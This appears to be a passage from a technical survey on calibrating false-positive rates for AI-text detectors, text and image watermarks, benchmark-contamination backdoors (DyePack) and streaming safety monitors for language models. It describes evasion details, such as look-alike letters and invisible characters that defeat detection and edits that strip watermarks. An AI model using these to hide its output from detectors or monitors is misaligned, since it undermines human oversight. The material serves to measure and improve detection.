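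As with length, the operator can calibrate each group separately if each item's group is known. A web platform knows which forum a post appeared in, but a teacher may not know a writer's first language and may have no right to ask. For cases where the group is unknown, Keevers trains and calibrates one detector per group and raises an alarm only if all of them do. The FPR is then at most α in every group, whatever the mixture of groups. If the groups share one score, this is equivalent to using the highest of their thresholds. The method misses more machine-written text, because a machine-written news item, for example, must also trigger the detector calibrated on Wikipedia.

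### Supporting a very low false-positive rate

A platform that screens a million human-written posts at an FPR of 0.1% will still wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. Two detectors from October 2026 are designed for rates near this level, with different kinds of support for those rates.

*IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces IdeaLens, which is designed to detect AI-generated ideas instead of AI-generated wording. A language model reduces each document to an outline, and the detector scores the outline. The calibration set has 80,000 human documents, 10,000 in each of eight formats, such as news articles and personal blogs. Rajendhran and colleagues set a threshold only if they expect at least 25 calibration documents to exceed it. The lowest false-positive rate they can target is therefore about 0.03% for all formats together and 0.25% for a single format.

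The minimum of 25 expected false positives limits how far the realised FPR is likely to differ from the target by chance. If the calibration documents are independent and represent the texts the detector will be used on, the realised FPR is between about 0.65 and 1.4 times the target for 95% of calibration sets. With three expected false positives, the range is 0.2 to 2.4 times the target.

*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) sets its threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate using 3,000 human documents, which allows about three false positives. The detector first removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters, because adding them to machine text cut the share Binoculars caught from 75.5% to between 2% and 4%. It then combines the Binoculars score with a small classifier for each section of a website, such as reviews, recipes or Reddit posts.

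Cui and colleagues compensate for the small calibration set by checking the threshold on 7,521 other human-written documents. For each section they compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest FPR at which a detector would still have at least a 5% chance of raising as few false alarms as it did. A detector passes if the bound is at most 1% in every section and overall. A section of 1,000 documents passes with four false alarms (a bound of 0.91%) but fails with five (1.05%). The reviews section has only 521 documents, so it passes with one false alarm (0.91%) but fails with two (1.20%).

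| Detector | Machine text caught | False alarms in 7,521 | Highest section bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars on cleaned text | 50.5% | 7 | 0.91% |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 8 | 0.91% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 21 | 1.44% |
| DeBERTa, trained on labelled text | 82.8% | 7 | 1.20% |
| RADAR | 0.3% | 2 | 1.20% |

Fast-DetectGPT fails on poetry and on Reddit posts, and its overall FPR is almost three times the target. The case against DeBERTa is much weaker. Its upper bound of 1.20% comes from two flagged reviews out of 521, and it would have passed with two out of 1,000. A detector fails the check when the data cannot rule out an FPR above 1%, which can happen with small samples even if the true rate is far lower.

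Passing does not show that a detector meets the 0.1% target either. NormDetect's overall bound is 0.19%, and its bounds for single sections are several times higher. Certifying 0.1% in one section would require about 3,000 human-written documents with no false positives.

The same arithmetic applies to any report of zero false positives. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a zero false-positive rate for two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, because neither flagged any of 200 human texts. The upper bound on each detector's rate is 1.5%. A larger test in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) lowers the bound for Pangram to 0.03%, since Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 older web pages. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages.

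The DKW bound is too loose at these false-positive rates. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) proves a guarantee for a threshold set on human texts, with almost the same margin as DKW. Even with 80,000 texts and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.5 percentage points, five times a target rate of 0.1%.

A large calibration set does not help if the detector is then used on different kinds of text. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore report the measured FPR on each outside dataset. With a target FPR of 1%, IdeaLens flagged an average of 0.6% of human documents over 19 evaluations, but 4.8% in DetectRL-X, a set of mostly short texts. IdeaLens was trained and calibrated only on documents of at least 500 words. In DetectRL-X, it flagged 5.7% of human texts under 500 words and 0.5% of longer ones, though most of the other datasets showed no such gap.

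By contrast, it flagged only 0.01% of about 10,000 web pages from 2019. One likely reason is that some of the "human" calibration documents were machine-written. The calibration documents date from 2024 to 2026, and an earlier version of Pangram labeled them. Like other hidden outliers, the machine-written ones would have raised the threshold.

### What counts as a false positive

The FPR also depends on which labels count as positives. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on university application essays written before ChatGPT. Few essays were labeled "AI", but GPTZero's FPR rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident classifications also counted as positives.

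It is also not always clear which texts are harmless, because many people write a draft themselves and have a language model correct it. When a language model made minor corrections to student essays, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of them and IdeaLens flagged 0.5%. Pangram's flags are correct if a school forbids all AI wording, but they are false positives if it allows proofreading. A school that allows proofreading therefore needs corrected essays in its calibration set.

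### Non-native writers

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English-exam essays by Chinese students. The detectors wrongly flagged a large proportion of the essays, and one flagged nearly 98%, but they rarely flagged texts by native speakers, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). People writing in a second language tend to use more predictable words, so their text looks machine-written to a detector that measures predictability. Turnitin later reported that its detector had a significantly higher FPR for non-native writers only on texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

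The largest recent study, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native authors, including 104,752 from 2018 to 2022, and found false-positive rates from about 0% to 100%. Its thresholds are a problem because it converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 with fixed formulas and flagged everything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, this means flagging any text with an average above −5. The human passages of 200 tokens in Janga and Zhan's data averaged −3.46, so with a similar scoring model the rule would flag almost everyone, including native speakers. The published formula for Binoculars gives higher AI scores to higher ratios, although machine text has low ones, so that detector's false-positive rate of 0.1% may mean little.

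The study's comparison of each manuscript with a professionally edited version is more informative because the author and content stay the same. On the older manuscripts, editing raised the FPR of Fast-DetectGPT from 24.7% to 30.1% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 21.9% to 8.9%. Since the effect of editing depends on the detector, an operator who calibrates on published papers, which have usually been edited, cannot assume that the threshold suits unedited drafts.

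Current trained detectors do far better on the best available test. Rajendhran and colleagues ran them on 3,909 essays by English learners from the ELLIPSE collection. Pangram 4 and EditLens, an open detector, each flagged at most one essay, which puts the upper bound on the false-positive rate at about 0.12%. Across other datasets, Pangram 4 caught an average of 97% of machine-written documents and EditLens caught 82%, so they did not achieve this by flagging almost nothing. The detectors did no worse on essays under 500 words than on longer ones. The result covers only one collection of essays and does not extend to every detector or kind of learner.

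IdeaLens flagged 0.4% of the same essays with its general 1% threshold and 2.2% with separate thresholds for each format. Calibrating by group made the result worse because the groups were formats of web documents, and none consisted of essays by English learners.

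## Watermark detectors, whose null distribution is known by design

A company that runs a language model can make the model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, which ties the model's word choices to a secret key, a long random number. A detector that has the key can then check whether a passage follows the pattern. Someone who doesn't know the key can match the pattern only by chance, and that chance can be calculated. A watermark detector therefore doesn't need the samples of human writing that other detectors have to learn from.

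Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required companies to add machine-readable marks to generated text. Google uses the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini. Anthropic, in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), announced a version of SynthID-Text for future Claude models, and OpenAI introduced its own watermark, textGrain, in October 2026.

### From a secret key to a p-value

The simplest text watermark is the green list, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 and which later papers call KGW. Before the model writes each token, a random number generator seeded with a key and the preceding token or tokens (the context) puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list. The watermark then slightly raises the probability of green tokens. The detector rebuilds the lists from the key and the text and counts the green tokens, without running the model.

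In text written without the key, each token has probability γ of being green. If the T tokens are independent, the count S is binomial, and a passage with s green tokens has the p-value

p = P(S ≥ s) = Σ C(T, j) · γ^j · (1 − γ)^(T−j), summed over j from s to T,

where C(T, j) is the number of ways to choose j tokens from T. With γ = 1/4 and 20 tokens, an unmarked passage has five green tokens on average. It has ten or more with probability 1.4% and eleven or more with probability 0.39%, so a 1% rule flags passages with at least eleven. Longer passages give much stronger evidence. If half the tokens are green, the p-value is 1.4% for 20 tokens but about 7 in 100 million for 100 tokens.

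Early detectors used a normal approximation to the binomial. For 15 green tokens out of 20, the approximation gives a p-value of about 1 in 8 million, while the exact value is about 1 in 260,000. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez et al., 2023) found that such approximations produced far more false positives than intended and recommended the exact formula.

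Scott Aaronson proposed another design, Gumbel-max, in 2022. For each token v in the vocabulary, the generator draws a number r_v uniformly between 0 and 1. The model picks the token with the highest value of r_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the probability it gives that token. Averaged over the random numbers, each token still comes up with probability p_v, but the chosen tokens tend to have r close to 1. The detector adds up

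s = −Σ ln(1 − rₜ)

over the tokens in the passage. In unmarked text each rₜ is uniform, so each term is exponential with mean 1, by the probability integral transform in reverse. The sum of T independent terms has a Gamma distribution with shape T, and the p-value is

p = e^(−s) · Σ s^j / j!, summed over j from 0 to T − 1.

An unmarked passage of 100 tokens scores 100 on average, and a threshold of 124.7 gives a 1% false-positive rate. A normal approximation would put the threshold for one false positive in a million at 147.5, but the true rate at that threshold is 14 in a million.

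Other text watermarks use different scores, but the reasoning is similar. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) describes the usual null hypothesis as independent draws from a known distribution. This hypothesis does not depend on the writer's first language, the genre or the quality of the prose, all of which can shift the null distribution of a detector that doesn't use watermarks.

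### Why repeated phrases need special treatment

The weak point is the assumption that token scores are independent. When the same token follows the same context twice, the generator gives it the same colour or number both times, so the repetition adds to the count without providing new evidence.

Suppose one pair of context and token makes up ten of the 20 tokens in a passage, and the other ten pairs are all different. The repeated pair is green with probability 1/4, which gives ten green tokens. At least one of the other ten is also green 94% of the time, which brings the count to the threshold of eleven or above. The passage therefore has a 24% chance of a false alarm under a rule whose nominal rate is 0.39%. The count still averages five, but it varies far more than the binomial formula predicts.

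Fernandez and colleagues found an ordinary encyclopaedia entry that contained a long run of line breaks and had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ under a green-list watermark with a two-token context. The remedy is to score each pair of context and token only once. In the example, the detector would score eleven distinct pairs and use the binomial distribution for eleven trials.

The exact formulas were tested on 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens with each of ten keys. When each pair of context and token was scored only once, the measured false-positive rates matched the theoretical ones, even at very low rates. The exception was a watermark that ignored the context and used the same random numbers throughout. Its false-positive rate was slightly higher than the theoretical one. The results were pooled over the ten keys, so the match is only weak evidence about any single key.

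### An average over keys

The p-value formulas treat the text as fixed and the key as random. They guarantee that a randomly drawn key will flag any given passage written without it with probability at most α. But a company draws one key and uses it on millions of passages, and the people who wrote them care about the share that this key flags. As with calibration sets, the guarantee is only marginal, so it limits the average FPR over draws. Limiting the FPR for the draw in use requires conditional validity.

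*AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) uses a deliberately bad watermark to show how much the false-positive rate for one fixed key can differ from the rate over random keys. The key divides the vocabulary at random into 100 classes, and the detector flags a text if its last token is in the first class. With a random key, any given text has a 1% chance of being flagged. But one key in 100 puts the full stop in the first class, and with that key, the detector flags most human writing.

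In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in seven text watermark detectors and three image watermark detectors. They drew 1,000 keys for each detector and usually tested every key on 10,000 unmarked items per dataset, with texts cut to their first 1,000 tokens. The target FPR was 1%, and they called a key bad on a dataset if it flagged more than 1.5% of the items. A key with a true rate of 1% flags about 100 items in 10,000, with a standard deviation of about ten, so it would almost never flag more than 150 by chance.

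GaussMark is the clearest example because its null distribution is known exactly. Its key is a matrix of normally distributed random numbers, and the company adds a scaled-down copy of it to the model's weights. For each passage, the detector computes the gradient, the direction of change in those weights that would most increase the passage's probability. The score measures how closely the gradient aligns with the key. For any fixed passage, if the key is drawn at random, the score follows an exact standard normal distribution.

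As the theory predicts, GaussMark's average FPR was between 0.97% and 1.00% on all eleven text datasets. But the share of bad keys ranged from 0.4% on Wikipedia to 17.1% on chat logs from an Ubuntu support channel. On the web collection Nemotron-CC, the average FPR was 1.00%, but 9.7% of keys were bad.

A small similarity between texts is enough to cause this. Suppose that the gradients of different texts partly point the same way, so that any two texts' scores have correlation c over random keys. If the scores are normal, each can be written as √c · A + √(1 − c) · B, where A depends only on the key and B varies from text to text. For a key with a given A,

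FPR = 1 − Φ((2.326 − √c · A) / √(1 − c)).

The average of this expression over keys is exactly 1% for any c, so it does not show how much the FPR varies between keys. With c = 5%, a typical key (A = 0) has an FPR of 0.85%, but 17% of keys exceed 1.5% and one in a thousand exceeds 4.7%. The many keys slightly below 1% offset the minority well above it.

### Which texts share a pattern

For green lists, the shared pattern is common word pairs. The standard version of KGW uses one token of context, and words such as "the" precede a large share of all tokens. A key that happens to put common nouns on the green list after "the" therefore raises the green-token count in nearly every English text. Gumbel-max has the same weakness, as does TextSeal, a variant that switches between two keys to make the output more varied. These three schemes had average false-positive rates of 0.84% to 0.95%, below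 the target, but 3% to 15% of their keys were bad, depending on the dataset.

A longer context makes each pair rarer. Dao and colleagues tested simplified versions of KGW and Gumbel-max with four tokens of context instead of one. On C4, a large collection of web pages, the share of bad keys fell from 11.8% and 10.4% to zero. On Python code it fell only to 1.6% and 2.7%, since code repeats long phrases such as licence notices. Longer contexts also make a watermark easier to remove, because changing one word disturbs the random numbers for several tokens after it.

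SynthID-Text and textGrain both use four tokens. SynthID-Text runs a tournament among candidate tokens that favours those with high random numbers, called g-values. TextGrain gives each token a score that depends on the key and steers the model towards tokens with lower scores, within a limit set by how freely the model can choose the next token. Dao and colleagues tested textGrain with a Gamma null, and SynthID-Text with a simple detector that averages the g-values and calculates its p-value from a formula. Neither had any bad keys on C4 or Wikipedia, but 3.8% to 5.1% of their keys were bad on code and Nemotron-CC.

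### Calibrating the key on real text

A company can avoid relying on an average over keys by setting a conformal threshold for its own key on a sample of unmarked text. The false-positive guarantee then applies to that key, but only if new texts are exchangeable with the sample.

Dao and colleagues calibrated the threshold for each key on 10,000 passages from C4, which was enough to keep the realised FPR close to 1% on new text of the same kind. The table shows the share of bad keys with the theoretical threshold and with the calibrated one.

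| Detector | C4, held out | Python code | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 9.6%, 0.1% | 7.5%, 23.8% | 13.7%, 15.2% |
| TextSeal | 9.1%, 0.0% | 10.9%, 25.3% | 13.8%, 14.3% |
| Gumbel-max | 10.4%, 0.2% | 11.0%, 23.8% | 14.5%, 15.5% |
| GaussMark | 2.4%, 0.0% | 2.5%, 7.4% | 9.7%, 10.2% |
| SynthID-Text, simple detector | 0.0%, 0.0% | 3.8%, 5.1% | 5.1%, 6.3% |
| textGrain | 0.0%, 0.0% | 4.4%, 4.6% | 4.5%, 5.3% |

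Calibration fixed nearly every key on held-out C4 passages, but it made things worse on code, tripling the share of bad keys for KGW.

The reason is that calibrating on web text corrects for a key's effect on web text, which can differ from its effect on code. Suppose a key shifts the scores of web text by a and those of code by b. With the theoretical threshold, the error on code comes from b. Calibrating on web text subtracts a, leaving b − a. If a and b have the same variance across keys and correlation r, the variance of b − a is 2(1 − r) times that of b, so calibration reduces the error only if r is above one half. For one-token contexts, the correlation between a key's false-positive rates on two datasets averaged only about one third. Calibration also removes the margin that had kept the average FPR of some schemes below 1%.

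The same effect occurs with image watermarks. Tree-Ring writes a pattern into the random noise that an image generator starts from. The detector runs the generator backwards to estimate that noise, then checks it for the pattern. Calibrating Tree-Ring's keys on everyday photographs left almost no bad keys for similar photographs, but raised the share of bad keys for chest X-rays from 4.3% to 40.1%.

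A check on images from one source would have missed this. In *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) set thresholds for Tree-Ring and six other watermarks at the 99th percentile of scores for unmarked images. When they set and checked the thresholds on different parts of the same collection, the average false-positive rates were between 0.8% and 1.2%.

Text from one source also changes over time. Dao and colleagues calibrated keys on web pages from one year and tested them on pages from later years, up to 2025. For KGW, TextSeal and Gumbel-max, the share of bad keys grew steadily with the gap between the two years. It grew less for GaussMark, and hardly at all for textGrain and the simple SynthID-Text detector.

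### The SynthID detector on code

The largest failure involved another SynthID-Text detector, the "Bayesian" detector, which learns from examples how to combine the g-values into a score. Google DeepMind's paper on SynthID-Text concentrates on this detector. The detector's score has no known null distribution, so calibration is the only way to set a threshold.

With every key calibrated on C4, the average FPR was 1.1% on held-out C4 passages. It was 34.1% on Python code, where some keys exceeded 40%. The average was about 20% on court opinions and European Parliament proceedings, 10.7% on Enron emails, and only 0.4% on Wikipedia. All 1,000 keys were bad on code, parliamentary proceedings, court opinions, emails and chat logs. This detector also drifted fastest over time.

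Every key fails in the same way, so the random choice of key does not explain the failure. The watermark does not explain it either, because the simple detector reads the same g-values and flagged an average of 0.97% of the same code. The learned score responds to something in code that the web passages did not adequately represent. In these tests, the simple detector caught 97.8% of marked 1,000-token passages and the learned one caught practically all. The learned score therefore improved detection by about two percentage points but gave up a null distribution that anyone can calculate. This tradeoff looks particularly poor for code, since Anthropic notes that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text. Code often has to be exact, which leaves the model few free choices.

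Dao and colleagues do not know how closely their detectors match the ones in service. They suspect that Google uses a version of the learned detector but cannot confirm it. They rebuilt textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report, which OpenAI still planned to expand, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Their unmarked texts also came from public datasets, which may differ from what users would submit to a deployed detector. A company may calibrate on a broader mixture than C4 or set a separate threshold for code. The 34% figure therefore shows how this kind of detector can perform when its calibration data are too narrow, but does not measure the performance of any company's service.

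Outsiders can do little to settle the matter, because OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson welcomed the law but was disappointed that the public lacks effective detection tools.

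### A stricter cut-off that protects almost every key

A company can limit the risk of a bad key without any calibration data. Let R be a key's FPR on some kind of text when the detector flags p-values at or below t. R is never negative, and if the p-values are valid over random keys, its average is at most t. Markov's inequality then gives

P(R > a) ≤ t/a

for any rate a. Setting t = a · δ makes this probability at most δ. Dao and colleagues call such a detector PAC-valid, after the "probably approximately correct" framework in learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ the company draws a key whose FPR is at most a.

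To keep the overall risk at α, they require a + δ ≤ α, so that the chance of drawing a bad key and the chance of a false alarm from a good one add up to no more than α. The product a · δ is largest when both are α/2, which gives the cut-off

t = α²/4.

For α = 1%, the detector flags only p-values at or below 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000, so at most 0.5% of keys can have an FPR above 0.5%. Gloaguen and colleagues suggested an earlier form of this remedy, which divides the p-value by the share of keys that the company will allow to exceed the target FPR. If the company tolerates 5% of keys having an FPR above 1%, the cut-off is 0.05%.

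The guarantee doesn't require a sample that resembles future texts, so it still holds if the population changes. But it applies to each population separately, and a key that is good for essays may be bad for code. If a company wants one key to be good for ten kinds of text, with the same 0.5% risk, it has to divide the cut-off by ten again. Dao and colleagues also prove that no looser cut-off gives the same guarantee for every valid detector, although a particular watermark may not need one this strict.

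In their tests, no watermark with a theoretical p-value had any bad keys at the stricter cut-off. The table shows the percentage of 1,000-token watermarked passages detected.

| Detector | TPR at a cut-off of 1% | TPR at a cut-off of 0.0025% |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| KGW | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| TextSeal | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Gumbel-max | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| SynthID-Text, simple detector | 97.8% | 93.4% |
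| GaussMark | 99.4% | 89.4% |

Each watermark's text came from the model used in that watermark's standard set-up, which explains some of the differences. When Dao and colleagues generated all the text with one model, the loss was small for every scheme.

A stricter cut-off lowers detection rates more for short passages. For Gumbel-max, the threshold rises from about 7.5% to 13% above the unmarked average for 1,000 tokens, and from 25% to 46% above it for 100 tokens. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, at a target FPR of 1%, caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. If marked and unmarked scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, the stricter cut-off would reduce these rates to roughly 19% and 47%. Editing weakens the signal further. Even with the 1% target, OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words had changed.

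Gloaguen and colleagues measured a similar loss of detection power in replies of 200 to 300 tokens. They had AI agents design new watermarks, and rejected a design if, for too many of its keys, the detector flagged too much unmarked text. Designs by the model GPT-6 Astra came with a proof that most keys were sound, which made their p-values conservative. Relaxing the p-values of the best of these designs until it only just passed the empirical check raised its detection rate on paraphrased text by 13 to 15 percentage points.

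The remedy does not work for the learned SynthID detector, because Markov's inequality needs p-values that are valid for any text, and calibrated p-values are valid only for text like the calibration sample. With n calibration passages, calibrated p-values also cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), so a cut-off of 1 in 40,000 would require about 40,000 passages for every key. For high-stakes uses, Dao and colleagues recommend avoiding calibrated watermark detectors and publishing the spread of false-positive rates over many keys and several datasets, along with the results for a single key.

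### Random markers in a benchmark

The same idea can show whether a language model has trained on the questions of a public test. Such training inflates the model's score. In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B once on a set of multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 16.1% to 47.5%.

DyePack plants backdoors in a test before its release. The test's creators choose B trigger phrases and assign each one a target answer, drawn at random from K options. They add questions that contain a trigger and mark its target as the correct answer, even when it is wrong. A model trained on the test learns to give the target answer when a question contains the trigger. To check a model, the creators find its most frequent answer for each trigger and count how many of these match the targets.

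A clean model's favourite answers cannot depend on targets it has never seen. Each one therefore matches with probability 1/K, and because the creators drew the targets independently, the number of matches is binomial with B trials. This holds even for a model that always answers "C". The chance of at least m matches is

Σ C(B, j) · (1/K)^j · (1 − 1/K)^(B−j), summed over j from m to B.

With eight triggers and ten options, a clean model matches at least seven targets with probability 7.3 in 10 million.

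Cheng and colleagues tested five language models before and after one round of training on each test. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, four of the trained models matched all eight targets and the fifth matched seven. On Big-Bench-Hard, which has seven options, all five matched all eight; a clean model would do so with probability 1.7 in 10 million. No clean model matched more than one of eight on either test. The method also works for free-form answers if the creators sort them into groups, for example by how they begin. With six triggers, it identified every model trained on the instruction dataset Alpaca at an FPR of 0.127%, which corresponds to a threshold of four matches.

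These probabilities average over possible draws of the targets, just as watermark p-values average over keys, but the creators draw the targets only once. Clean models that tend to give similar answers can match the same targets. With a single trigger on MMLU-Pro, two of the five clean models matched the target, although each had only a 10% chance. Using many triggers makes this problem negligible. By Markov's inequality, if the creators flag models that match at least seven of eight targets, there is at most a 0.073% chance that they draw targets that more than one in 1,000 clean models would match often enough to be flagged.

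## Alarms on continuous streams

Many detectors monitor continuous streams, such as a pump's vibrations, the requests to a server or a chatbot's replies. They score each new reading and can raise an alarm at any step, so every step adds another chance of a false alarm. The readings also depend on one another, so the ranking argument for conformal p-values may not apply. Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that exchangeability is hard to justify for a deployed language model, because users adapt to earlier replies and the model and its information sources change.

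### Error per step, per run and over unlimited time

If a detector has an FPR of 1% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is about 63%. With one reading per second, the detector averages 864 false alarms a day. Dependence between steps doesn't change the average, but the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps can then be anything from 1%, if all the steps raise alarms together, to 100%, if exactly one of the 100 steps always raises a false alarm.

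An operator therefore has to decide what the 1% refers to. A per-step rate is the share of harmless steps that the detector flags. A per-run rate is the chance that a harmless run, such as a conversation or a flight, sets off at least one alarm. For runs of 100 steps, a per-step rate of 0.01% keeps the per-run rate at or below 1%, however the steps depend on one another.

The operator of a monitor that runs indefinitely may want to limit the chance that it ever raises a false alarm. If steps are independent, any fixed per-step false-positive rate above zero makes a false alarm certain eventually. At 0.01%, the first comes after 10,000 steps on average. The rate could instead shrink over time, for example to 1%/(t(t + 1)) at step t, which adds up to 1% over all steps. By step 100, however, the detector could flag only p-values below about one in a million.

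A maintenance team that can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to control the false discovery rate over the whole stream. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values before it sets a cut-off, but a stream requires a decision at each step. Alpha-investing procedures set each cut-off based on earlier decisions. Each test uses up part of a limited error allowance, and each alarm restores some of it. *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection* (Krönert, Célisse and Hattab, 2023) rejects these procedures for conformal p-values because they detect too few anomalies.

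Suppose a procedure sets the p-value cut-off for test t at 10%/(t(t + 1)) until its first alarm. With 999 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 0.1%. The cut-off drops below that at the tenth test, so a procedure that raises no alarm in the first nine tests never will. Krönert and colleagues instead apply a modified Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to parts of the stream, and choose the size of the calibration set so that control within each part gives control over the whole stream.

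### Fitting the tail for very rare alarms

At one reading per second, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means slightly less than one false alarm a day. Setting that threshold by ranking would take at least 99,999 harmless scores. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) proposed extrapolating from a smaller sample. Its method, SPOT, relies on a theorem that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

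The operator first picks u, often the 98th percentile of the harmless scores, and subtracts it from every score above it. Fitting the generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses gives a scale σ and a shape ξ. If a share p_u of all scores lies above u, then

P(S > u + y) ≈ p_u · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to the target rate α and solving for the threshold gives

T = u + (σ/ξ) · ((p_u/α)^ξ − 1).

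When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and T = u + σ · ln(p_u/α). A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means scores have an upper limit.

The threshold depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. With p_u = 2%, α = 1 in 100,000 and σ = 1, the threshold is 7.6 above u if ξ = 0 and 17.9 above u if ξ = 0.2. An operator who estimates ξ as 0 when it is actually 0.2 gets a false-positive rate of about 1 in 5,000, twenty times the target. When ξ is near zero, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.07 with 200 excesses and 0.18 with 30, so an error of this size is common with 30 excesses.

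The method assumes that the excesses come from one stable distribution, that they are not strongly dependent, and that u is high enough for the theorem to be accurate. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes the trade-off in choosing u. If u is too high, few excesses remain and the fit is noisy, but if it is too low, the excesses include scores that do not belong to the tail.

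SPOT also updates the threshold as the stream continues. *Online Electric Vehicle Charging Detection Based on Memory-based Transformer* (2024) explains that scores between u and T are added to the excesses and change the fit, while scores above T raise an alarm and leave the fit unchanged. This keeps anomalies out of the null distribution, but if harmless scores move above T permanently, the detector flags all of them and never adapts. A variant called DSPOT follows gradual drift by subtracting a moving average of recent normal readings.

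*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) measured false-positive rates for generalised Pareto thresholds on seven datasets. The detector fits a mixture of normal distributions to harmless data and gives a high score to any point that is improbable under the mixture.

| Dataset | Number of features | FPR at a 1% target | FPR at a 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% |
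| KDD-smtp | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% |

Asadi attributes the high rates in the last two rows to the difficulty of estimating a distribution with many features. Setting the thresholds from scores on the training data probably also contributed. Even the smallest training sets had about 3,000 harmless points, enough to set a 0.1% threshold by ranking, so the experiment does not test the extrapolation to very rare alarms that motivates the method.

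Some applications do not need that extrapolation. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses the 98th percentile as u and a target of 1%, so the fitted tail only has to extend from 2% to 1%. It requires at least 30 excesses, or about 1,500 scores, and with that many the threshold could be set by ranking the scores.

### Calibrating on whole runs

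If a stream divides into separate runs, an operator can treat each run as one item. The readings within a run may depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. To control the per-run false-positive rate, the operator finds the highest score in each harmless calibration run and ranks a new run's highest score among those maxima. The calibration maxima give the null distribution of the maximum directly, without the formula for independent scores that backdoor detectors use.

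*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models. After each step of an output, a separate model estimates the probability that the output is safe or correct. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold. With 99 safe calibration runs and a 5% target, the threshold may flag at most four of them, since (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5%. This gives marginal validity, meaning that the 5% limit holds on average over calibration sets. A stricter version uses an upper confidence bound to achieve conditional validity, meaning that the limit holds for most individual calibration sets.

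Both versions kept false alarms within their targets in tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. The share of harmful or wrong outputs they caught depended on the signal. With a safety model specially trained for the FineHarm dataset, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in that dataset. With the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard, they caught less than 80% in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions by the model Mistral-7B when the signal came from a model trained to check mathematical steps, but only about 50% when it came from Mistral's own token probabilities.

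Using whole runs also solves the problem of alarms that affect later scores. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) monitors predictions of how long a machine will last, before an AI agent acts on them. A machine's remaining life should not rise, and it should fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. ConfGuard therefore compares each new prediction with the last k accepted predictions for the same machine, adjusted for the cycles since then. If a prediction differs too much, ConfGuard sends it to a person and leaves it out of later comparisons. One rejection can cause more, because the next predictions are then compared with outdated ones. Successive predictions are also strongly dependent, since each uses a 30-cycle window that shares 29 cycles with the previous one.

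To calibrate the monitor, the researchers run it on m harmless histories and record the share of windows it flags in each. They start with thresholds based on single windows and raise them until

(L₁ + … + Lₘ + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ is the share flagged in history i. Raising the thresholds can occasionally increase this share, because accepting one more prediction changes the later comparisons. The calculation therefore uses the largest share at the chosen setting or any looser one. The guarantee covers the average share of windows flagged in a new history, not the chance of at least one alarm. A 5% target requires at least 19 histories and a 1% target at least 99.

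The table shows the share of harmless windows flagged for 100 simulated jet engines at a 5% target. For calibration on whole histories, the threshold for each half of the engines came from the other half.

| Accepted predictions used (k) | Calibrated on single windows | Calibrated on whole histories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

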